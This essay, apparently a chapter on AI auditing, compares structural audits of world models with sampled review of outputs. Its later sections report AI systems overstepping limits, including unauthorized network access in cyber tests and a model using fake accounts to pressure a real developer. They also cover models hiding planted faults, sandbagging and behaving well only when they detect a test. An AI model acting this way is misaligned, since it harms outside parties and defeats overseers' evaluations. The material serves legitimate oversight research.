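Suppose the AI that runs the battery now revises its 24-hour schedule every hour, as each new forecast arrives, and so issues 8,760 schedules a year. An engineer needs half an hour to review one. The first audit of the model takes 400 hours. Reading the formula takes a day of that, and the rest goes to surveying the line for sheltered stretches, comparing old forecasts with measurements and finding out where the heating numbers came from. Four re-audits during the year take 40 hours each, and the verifier's calculations take almost no time. The break-even number is then (400 + 4 × 40) ÷ 0.5 = 1,120 schedules, which the AI issues in 47 days. Over the whole year, the structural audit takes 560 hours, compared with 4,380 for reviewing every schedule.

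With the same figures but only one schedule a day, the structural audit saves little time. The AI needs three years to issue 1,120 schedules, and by then the engineers have done eight more re-audits. Each year the structural audit saves 182.5 hours of reviewing but requires 160 hours of re-auditing. At a net saving of 22.5 hours a year, recovering the initial 400 hours takes almost 18 years.

If the verifier rejects a tenth of the schedules and an engineer spends half an hour on each rejection, the cost v is 0.05 hours and the break-even number rises to 1,244. The capacity that a cautious model wastes also counts toward v. If that capacity costs more per schedule than half an hour of an engineer's time, the audit isn't worthwhile at any volume of schedules.

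The formula also overstates the structural audit's advantage by comparing it with a review of every decision, which few organizations would attempt. An engineer who samples 400 schedules a year spends 200 hours, well under the structural audit's 560. How much such a sample can reveal is a statistical question, but a sample of fewer than 1,120 schedules takes fewer hours than the structural audit in the first year.

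### A planning model corrected once and used for 48 tasks

An experiment by Guan and colleagues (2023) provides real numbers for part of the formula. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, they had GPT-4 write models of three small worlds in the planning domain definition language (PDDL): a household robot, a delivery business and changing a tyre. PDDL gives each action preconditions and effects. For example, the robot can switch on an appliance only if the appliance is off, and afterwards it is on. A conventional planning program can use such a model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

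Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors in GPT-4's models:

| World | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors marked | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 27 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 21 |
| Tyre changing | 13 | 108 | 4 | None |

Of these 59 errors, three broke the rules of the language, which a checking program can detect. The other 56 were factual. GPT-4's rule for picking an object up from a piece of furniture, for instance, ignored the possibility that something else was stacked on top of it. Nobody had to repair the code by hand. A person told GPT-4 in English what was wrong, and GPT-4 rewrote the rule. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages, because one user repeated an objection and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. (That the errors also total 59 is a coincidence.)

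With the corrected models, the planning program solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks. A language model planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. The planning program's remaining household failures came from GPT-4's translation of users' instructions into formal goals, so the faults were in the specification, not the world model.

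Without the models, about 23 of the 27 household plans and all 21 logistics plans would have needed correction. If one message had repaired each faulty plan, this would have taken 44 messages, fewer than the 59 it took to correct the models. The two worlds differ greatly. The household model had about 51 factual errors, since two of its 53 errors were errors of form. Using the corrected model cuts the failure rate from 85% to 5%, which saves about 0.8 of a correction per task. At that rate, it would take about 64 tasks to save as many corrections as the model needed, and the experiment had only 27. The logistics model needed at most two corrections, and two tasks were enough to save that many.

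Correcting a faulty plan probably takes more than one message. Guan and colleagues also tried a third arrangement, in which a program checked the language model's plans against the corrected PDDL model and reported each fault back, up to eight times per task. Success reached only 48% and 33%, and GPT-4 often produced the same plan again. If each of the 28 failed tasks used all eight reports, the language model received 224 reports on those tasks without producing a valid plan. A person could write the plan instead, but that takes longer than writing a sentence of feedback.

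On either estimate, the larger saving comes from later tasks. The household model needs the same corrections whether the robot performs 27 tasks or 2,700, as long as the later tasks involve the same 22 actions, while at an 85% failure rate the 2,700 tasks would produce about 2,300 faulty plans. The message count also underestimates F, because it covers reporting the errors but not the hours specialists spent finding them.

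Guan and colleagues also argue that correcting the model is no harder than correcting a plan, because a person checking a plan must already keep the action model and its chains of cause and effect in mind. For example, someone who objects that the robot cannot mash a potato and then pick it up is using the rule that mashed things can't be picked up. Correcting that rule in the model means nobody has to make the same objection again.

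The argument is right about which knowledge a plan reviewer uses, but reviewing one plan takes only some of it. The reviewer of a six-step plan has to consider at most six actions, and only in the states the robot passes through. The model's reviewer has to consider all 22 actions in every state that might arise, without a concrete example, such as a potato in a plan, as a reminder of what to check. The argument works best where the rules are common knowledge, as in a kitchen.

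The figures of 15% and 0% are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave language models 360 newly generated planning tasks, many far larger than those of 2023. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. As language models plan better, a formal model has fewer bad plans to prevent. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), planning through PDDL raised GPT-5.4 to a perfect score on three of four sets of tasks, and the model did much worse on those three on its own. For Gemini-3-flash, which averaged 97%, planning through PDDL changed the average by 0.1 percentage points.

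Measured by the number of plans users no longer have to repair, the formal model saved a lot of work in 2023 but may now save almost none. It still helps tell good plans from bad ones. A user whose AI plans correctly 97% of the time has to find the three bad plans in every hundred, and c is mostly the effort of looking for them. Corrêa and colleagues avoided that effort by using a validation program to check every plan against the task's exact rules, then discarding those that failed. Their benchmark tasks came with correct rules, but elsewhere somebody has to audit the rules first.

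### One mistake in every certified output

The break-even formula includes hours of work but not losses from undetected faults. The average loss can be misleading because a shared error repeats in every output it affects.

The year's 8,760 schedules could be at risk in two ways. Each schedule could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Or there could be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the audit missed a fault that spoils every schedule.

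| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty schedules | 8.76 | 8.76 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 277 |
| Chance of a year without any | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 100 | Practically none | 0.1% |

An operator who can repair a damaged wire nine times a year may prefer the first situation, although the average is the same. A shared fault usually affects only some outputs, such as those for hot, windless afternoons, but those outputs fail together.

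Shared errors can also raise the average harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) presents an economic model of farms that take their fertilizer recommendations from the same algorithm. If environmental harm grows with the square of the total excess, a shared error does far more harm than scattered ones. When 100 farms each miss the right amount by 10 kilograms in random directions, the errors largely cancel, and the squared total averages 10,000. If all 100 miss in the same direction, the total is 1,000 kilograms, and the squared total is a million. Each farm's recommendation is equally accurate in both cases, so evaluating the farms one by one wouldn't show the difference. The squared relationship is an assumption of the economic model, not a measured loss, but power lines could plausibly behave similarly. A grid can route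 power around one line that has to shut down, but it has much more trouble if a hundred lines certified with the same formula overheat on the same afternoon.

Reviewing decisions instead would not necessarily avoid repeated errors. One AI system proposes all of the battery's schedules, so its flaws also repeat from day to day, and engineers trained from the same handbook may overlook the same thing. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. They discuss decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and doubt the common claim that sharing an algorithm makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. A shared model is also more practical to correct than a hundred separate habits, because one correction applies to every later output.

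How long a fault goes uncorrected can matter more than how many hours the audit takes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the auditors missed the sheltered valley, that the valley would overheat under 100 schedules in a summer, and that each overheating does damage worth 200 hours of an engineer's time. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 × 200 = 1,000 hours, nearly twice as long as the year's audits take. A runtime monitor that stops the AI after the first overheating reduces the expected loss to 10 hours. But the monitor needs a sensor in the valley, and whoever decides where to put the sensors may have overlooked the valley for the same reason the auditors did.

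Operators can also buy a second, separately written model and accept only schedules certified under both. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows this, since it covers a set of world models as well as a single one. If the second model costs as much to audit as the first, the break-even number doubles to 2,240 schedules, or 93 days of hourly revisions. If each team has a 5% chance of missing the valley, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. That independence is doubtful, because the line engineers on both teams have read the same textbooks.

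### Small errors over many steps

A model that is nearly always right for one step can be unreliable over a long plan. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a plan of 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% for the same plan, the auditors would have to establish an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Long plans therefore make F larger, because the same model needs a stricter audit before anyone can rely on it.

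The power formula also needs an assumption about how errors are distributed across steps. It is valid if the chance of an error is at most ε at every step *given that no error has occurred yet*. If an auditor knows only that each step, taken alone, fails with a chance of at most ε, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, which is zero after 1,000 steps when ε is 0.001. The plan may do much better than either bound, because the clustering that makes losses from a shared error so uneven also makes an error-free run more likely. For example, if the only possible error is a single lasting fault with a chance of one in a thousand, the plan stays safe with probability 99.9% however long it is.

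Errors can also grow in size when a program predicts several steps ahead, because it starts each prediction from the state it predicted in the previous step. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error after H steps can grow roughly like εL^H ÷ (L − 1), where ε is the size of the largest single-step error, not a probability, and L is the factor by which the system can multiply the difference between two states in one step.

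In the battery model, temperature errors fade but charge errors add up. If a hot wire covers 95% of the way to its settled temperature in 42 minutes, as Roh and Kim assume, only about 1.4% of an error in its starting temperature remains after an hour, so L is close to zero. The battery's charge has an L of 1, so each error persists in full and new ones add to it. A model that overestimates the charge by one percentage point each hour is 24 points too high after a day, and a battery that runs empty early can't deliver the scheduled current. In a system with an L of 1.1, an error of 0.1 degrees per step would grow to almost 9 degrees in 24 steps.

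For the battery, the remedy is to measure the charge every hour and plan again from the measured value. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this kind of return to observed evidence useful, but reports that no known method eliminates compounding errors. Replanning also helps only if the operator can still change course, which is possible with the hourly schedule but not with a plan to demolish a building.

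An auditor who checks predictions one step at a time can approve the wrong model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a task of moving between two rooms. Their one-step errors were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116 times the error of a forecast that nothing moves. When the goal was close, planning success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. When the goal was further away, success was 54%, 12% and 20%, and the two more accurate versions did worse than random actions. Three versions on one task can't show how common such reversals are, but they do show that one-step accuracy is not a sufficient test.

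### Searching for plans finds the model's mistakes

A small calculation shows how strongly an AI's search for high-scoring plans can favour the model's faults.

Suppose the battery model wrongly certifies one possible schedule in 10,000 because it doesn't represent the sheltered valley. An auditor who tests 1,000 random schedules has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The AI then generates 100,000 candidates and submits the certified one that moves the most power. About ten of the candidates are faulty, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The heavy current that makes these schedules faulty also gives them the highest scores. So the AI submits a faulty schedule nearly every time, even though the model is correct for 99.99% of all candidates.

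In less extreme cases, the chance that the submitted schedule is faulty depends on how strongly the search favors faulty schedules. If the faults had nothing to do with the score, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. If the search is a thousand times as likely to choose any given faulty schedule as any given sound one, the chance is about 9%. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the model's errors tend to make plans look better than they are, which an overall error rate doesn't show.

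Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse the same effect in business decisions. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller when one option is better than the others. For options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first put it at 0.22, then corrected this to 0.54 in 2007.

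The more options the AI chooses from, the more the estimate for its chosen option tends to err on the optimistic side. The highest of 100,000 independent estimates of this kind averages about 4.4 standard deviations above the truth. If the battery model's temperature errors had a standard deviation of 2 °C and the AI chose the coolest-looking of 100,000 equally hot schedules, the wire would on average run nearly 9 °C hotter than predicted. Real schedules resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but a safety margin that suits an average schedule is still too small for a selected one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about confidence estimates, which can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans that a planner selects.

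Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in learned world models. Their planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the world model rated best, drew new sequences similar to those, and repeated this 30 times. After each round, the researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator. On a task that required steering through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The world model's rating of the plan kept improving throughout. The planner's final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point.

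Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data removed only some of the bad plans, and no score based on the model's predictions reliably separated bad plans from good ones. A small additional network that inferred the actions from the predicted states worked better. Penalizing plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to computing time.

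These world models were neural networks that nobody could read, and the planner was trying to reach a goal, not satisfy a safety specification. The selection works the same way on a readable model, but a reader has a better chance of removing its cause. On the wall task, the bad plans exploited training data whose position labels disagreed with the images. A network retrained on corrected labels reached 82%, somewhat better than the automatic check did without any corrections.

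A sound overapproximation avoids all of this, because any schedule that passes the verifier is safe, even one the AI finds after a billion attempts. This is an advantage over learned scores, which always leave something to exploit. However, the protection depends on complete coverage. Being right about 99.99% of the possible schedules doesn't provide 99.99% of the protection, because the AI's search may find an unsafe schedule among the rest.

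Reading some of the outputs becomes more valuable under heavy optimization. The auditor who tested 1,000 random candidates probably found nothing, but an engineer who compares the first few submitted schedules with temperatures measured in the valley will see the fault almost immediately. A few dozen such reviews would add perhaps 20 hours to the battery's 560.

### Changes that require a new audit

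The number of re-audits, k, depends as much on changes in the world as on the auditors. A new housing estate, a replaced section of wire or a cheap night rate can each make an audited assumption false. A re-audit recovers the time it takes only if at least R ÷ (c − v) outputs follow before the next change, which is 80 schedules for the battery. Hourly revisions produce that many within three and a half days. With one schedule a day and a change every three months, about 91 schedules follow each re-audit, just above the minimum, so the saving is only 22.5 hours a year.

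The 40-hour figure holds only if a change affects just part of the model. Ammann's planned database would recheck only the proofs that a new fact affects, but auditors would still have to work out which of their own earlier judgments the change has undermined. The cheap night rate leaves the wire formula unchanged but invalidates the assumption that households act independently, which may be in a different file under another engineer's name. If the engineers can't tell what a change affects, R approaches F, and the battery needs 800 schedules between changes instead of 80.

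Somebody also has to notice when a change happens. An operator can re-audit on fixed dates or whenever a runtime monitor raises an alarm. With fixed dates, the model stays wrong from the time of the change until the next audit. A monitor raises an alarm only after its sensors detect that the world no longer matches the model. World models that keep learning during use add another difficulty because the model itself changes. Wang and colleagues note that an update can invalidate an earlier safety claim, and that a changed model can make different plans look feasible even if the planning program stays the same. They found little evidence on whether repeated updates preserve safety in operation.

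A structural audit should handle replacement of the AI better than any other change. If the operator swaps the battery's AI for a newer one, the formula for the wire is still as accurate as before, while a year of reviewed schedules from the old AI is little evidence of how the new one will behave. A company that changes its AI every few months could save more time this way than it spent on the formula. But a newer AI may also compare more candidate schedules. If the old one compared 100 a day and the new one compares 100,000, the daily chance that a one-in-10,000 fault is among them rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The unchanged model may therefore need another audit, even if it was used safely for years with the old AI.

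A change of task can mean that auditing the model no longer saves any work. Auditing the household model saved work over many tasks because they all used the same 22 actions. A request to repair the toaster would need new actions, and somebody would have to check their preconditions. An AI agent that books a journey and then reorganizes a company's files may need a new model for each job. With one output per model, n is 1, and the audit is worthwhile only if F is smaller than c, meaning that reading the model takes less work than reading the result.

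## What can be learned from checking a sample of an AI's decisions

If an engineer reviews 400 of the battery's 8,760 schedules from one year and finds all of them sound, they still can't rule out that about 65 of the year's schedules were faulty.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of decisions that are faulty and n the number that a reviewer draws at random. The chance that the whole sample is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean sample would be, and statisticians commonly draw the line at a chance of 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

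p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, since that chance also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand.

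| Clean decisions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time the battery's AI needs to issue them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Under a day | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 12.5 days | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 125 days | 1,500 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 342 years | 1.5 million |

One faulty decision in the sample raises the upper bound on the fault rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 300 decisions with a single fault support only the claim that the rate is below about 1.6%. An engineer who reviews every hourly schedule for a year and finds no faults still can't rule out an underlying rate of three faulty schedules a year.

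In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, a self-driving car travels a million miles without a failure, and its developers conclude that it fails less than once per million miles. The test supports that conclusion with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for a flight computer takes three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or 342 years with a thousand computers running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish rates this low.

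They also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs still takes far too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side would let each program fail more often than the whole system may, but only if the programs fail independently. Demonstrating independence requires observing how often they fail together, and those joint failures are too rare to test for. An operator who buys a second battery model has the same problem, because no feasible amount of experience would confirm that both teams miss the valley only 0.25% of the time.

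Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how confident a reviewer should be after seeing no failures. For a reviewer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next m cases are clean after n clean ones is about n ÷ (n + m). After one clean year, the battery's operator should therefore expect about a one in two chance of a second clean year and a one in eleven chance of ten more. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, which a structural audit tries to supply. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining tests with other evidence would help, but not enough to validate complex software at the highest levels of dependability.

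Cars have to meet a less extreme standard. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Developers would update the software during that time, so by the end most of the miles would be evidence about versions no longer in use.

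### What a clean sample takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the sample resembles the decisions nobody examined. Suppose heatwaves make up 3% of the year and none of the engineer's 400 schedules covers one. Every schedule for those hours could be wrong, so the bound on the error rate for the whole year rises from 0.75% to about 3.7%.

The results of a review can depend heavily on which records reviewers check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents. In August, staff found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then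 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further incident of similar severity.

The fourth incident was not among the original 141,000 cases, so reading them more carefully could not have revealed it. A reviewer who checks a sample needs some idea of where trouble can occur to decide which cases belong in the pool, and that idea can omit things, just as a world model can.

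All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. Failures that cluster like this undermine the assumption that the cases are independent. If the battery's engineer reads 400 consecutive schedules, the sample covers less than 17 days. If the weather hardly changes within a day, the sample contains little more information about weather than one schedule from each of 17 days would, and the bound is closer to 16% than to 0.75%.

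The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that ChatGPT's underlying model and then its ways of interacting with users changed in less than a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the operator replaces the battery's AI every 90 days, each version issues 2,160 schedules. Even if reviewers check every schedule and find no problems, the result supports a bound of only 0.14%, and the version is about to be replaced by the time they finish.

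A reviewer who overlooks some bad decisions needs a larger sample. If the reviewer recognizes a share s of them and finds none in a sample of n decisions, the upper bound on the rate of bad decisions becomes 3 ÷ (s × n). Someone who notices half of them would therefore have to check 600 decisions and find no faults to support a bound of 1%. If the reviewer cannot recognize a kind of fault, no sample is large enough to reveal it. For example, an operator who only compares planned currents with the forecast will approve every schedule that overheats the line in the sheltered valley, unless a sensor there shows the overheating. The only direct way to measure s is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds.

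Finally, the AI has to behave in the sample as it does elsewhere. Suppose an AI makes bad decisions 5% of the time but none when it detects a test, which it does in 95% of test cases. A test of 300 cases then has a 47% chance of finding no bad decisions. That result would support an upper bound of 1% on the rate of bad decisions, which is a fifth of the true rate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to pressure a real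 developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. Either explanation fits the test results, but a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test may behave very differently in use.

The 43 runs also show that a small sample can reveal frequent failures. At the observed failure rate of 21%, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of exposing the problem. The rate is uncertain, between about 11% and 35%, and it applies to a model with live internet access and without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models.

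Sampling from records of ordinary work avoids most of the difficulty with tests, because the AI doesn't know which decisions somebody will read later. The battery's reviewer can do this easily, but a company that wants to know whether its AI would help an attacker has to test it before release, when no such records exist.

### Choosing cases where trouble is likely

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of work by dividing the decisions into groups and sampling the risky groups more heavily. Suppose the danger is greatest in hot, still hours, which make up 5% of the battery's year. A random sample of 400 schedules would include about 20 from those hours, and finding no errors in them would support an upper bound of 14% on the error rate there. If the engineer instead checks 300 schedules from hot, still hours and 100 from the rest, finding no errors would support bounds of 1% for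 the hot, still hours and 3% for the rest.

The change raises the bound for the year as a whole from 0.75% to almost 3%, but it is worthwhile if the engineer is right about where faults occur. Dividing the year by temperature and wind requires knowing that they matter, so a weighted sample already relies on a rough model of the line. An engineer who doesn't know about the sheltered valley won't make it a separate group.

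Reviewers also learn more if they record how close each decision came to failing, not just whether it failed. Four hundred hours of measurements might show that the battery's heating number usually stays below 42 but reached 47, 48 and 49 on three still afternoons. No schedule failed, but an engineer can see that a value above 50 is plausible.

Jones and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt in a test set, they estimated the probability that the model gives a specified harmful response, even when that probability was too small for the response to appear in a few attempts. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts might produce the response one time in a million, the worst of 1,000 one time in 100,000,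 and the worst of 10,000 one time in 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of ten million prompts will produce it one time in ten. The method could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained.

This tells evaluators much more than the rule of three, which would count all 10,000 prompts as clean and give only an upper bound of 0.03%. But they have to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, draw their prompts from something like real use, and assume that the trend continues unchanged. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password would show no trend.

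### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers have begun to measure how often auditors find faults in an AI's behaviour. In an auditing game, the organizers train a model to have a hidden fault and give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had the objective of exploiting its reward system, even though its makers had trained it to conceal this objective. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

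Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and many more target models. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour had four versions, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

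The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The investigator did 16 runs on each target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
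| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the investigator's side dictates | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools depended on a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped on some targets, but never as much as the best prompting tools.

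Behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, like flattery, were easy to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who asks ordinary questions could sample its answers for a long time without seeing the favouritism. When a tool made the model write user messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Without the tool, the investigator would have had to guess which group of cases to sample.

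Investigators often missed a model's fault even when they had evidence of it. One model's replies grew more excited as a conversation went on. Transcripts described this directly, but investigators mistook it for an attempt to please the user. A tool meant to increase honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and investigators spent their effort on those.

Success depended heavily on how the target model was trained. Across all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and assume that sound models never cause false alarms. If an investigation finds no fault, that chance falls to 4.5% with a detection rate of 58%, but only to 8% with a rate of 22.2%.

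These rates could be too low or too high for current audits. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults planted through narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of target a real misaligned model would resemble.

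### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

With a real model, there is no known correct answer to check an audit against. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that people did not intend. One claim in this argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how the models were trained, and tests of the finished models. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

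METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication.

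The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

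The conclusion depends mainly on what the models cannot do, so it will weaken as they improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about an earlier model, cited weeks of public use without a major incident as one reason for confidence. Public use provides a very large sample, but this argument counts only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. The review also warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

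More access helps the auditor more than it helps the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment about the evidence. A formal world model would avoid this problem only if the company published it in full.

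Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

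### How financial auditors combine the two methods

Brundage et al. and Manheim et al. both point to financial auditing as a model for auditing AI, mainly because financial auditors see confidential records and report to outsiders. The auditors' methods are just as relevant. Financial auditors distinguish between *tests of controls*, which examine the rules meant to prevent errors and whether staff follow them, and *substantive procedures*, which examine the figures, often by checking individual transactions.

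Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above £10,000. An auditor who tests this control may notice that a manager can avoid it by splitting a payment of £36,000 into four of £9,000. That finding applies to all payments, including future ones. An auditor who tests transactions traces individual payments to an invoice, a delivery and a supplier, and may find a payment that has two genuine signatures but went to a supplier that doesn't exist.

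A structural audit resembles a review of how the controls are designed. A properly installed verifier checks every output, so it applies its rules more reliably than an accounts department, where staff can forget a signature. But the design can still have a gap, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans may find it as readily as the manager found the £10,000 threshold. A sampling audit resembles the test of transactions.

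The international auditing standard ISA 330 requires auditors to carry out substantive procedures on every material category of figures, however good a company's controls look, because the auditors' assessment of the risks may be wrong and managers can override controls. Auditors must also test the controls when examining the figures can't provide enough evidence, as can happen with highly automated processing. An AI that issues thousands of outputs a day fits that description, so the same logic calls for both a structural audit of the model and a check of a sample of its outputs.

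Auditors also weight their samples by money, and the rule of three applies there too. Suppose a company's books list £10 million of unpaid customer invoices, and the auditor can tolerate a total overstatement of £300,000. The auditor divides £300,000 by three to get £100,000, then examines the invoice that contains every hundred-thousandth pound, making about 100 selections. Larger invoices are more likely to be selected, and any invoice of £100,000 or more is certain to be. If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor has 95% confidence that the total overstatement is below £300,000.

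A sample drawn from a company's books can't include an invoice that the company never recorded. To look for missing invoices, auditors start from other records, such as deliveries, and check whether each one led to an invoice. A reviewer of the battery could similarly start from sensor alarms, repairs and complaints, and work back to the schedules behind them.

The comparison with financial auditing is limited because auditors can ignore errors too small to matter to an investor. With a tolerance of £300,000, a sample of 100 is enough. If a single decision by an AI could kill people, the tolerable number of failures may be far below one, which would require a sample in the millions.

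### Harms nobody modelled and failures nobody will sample

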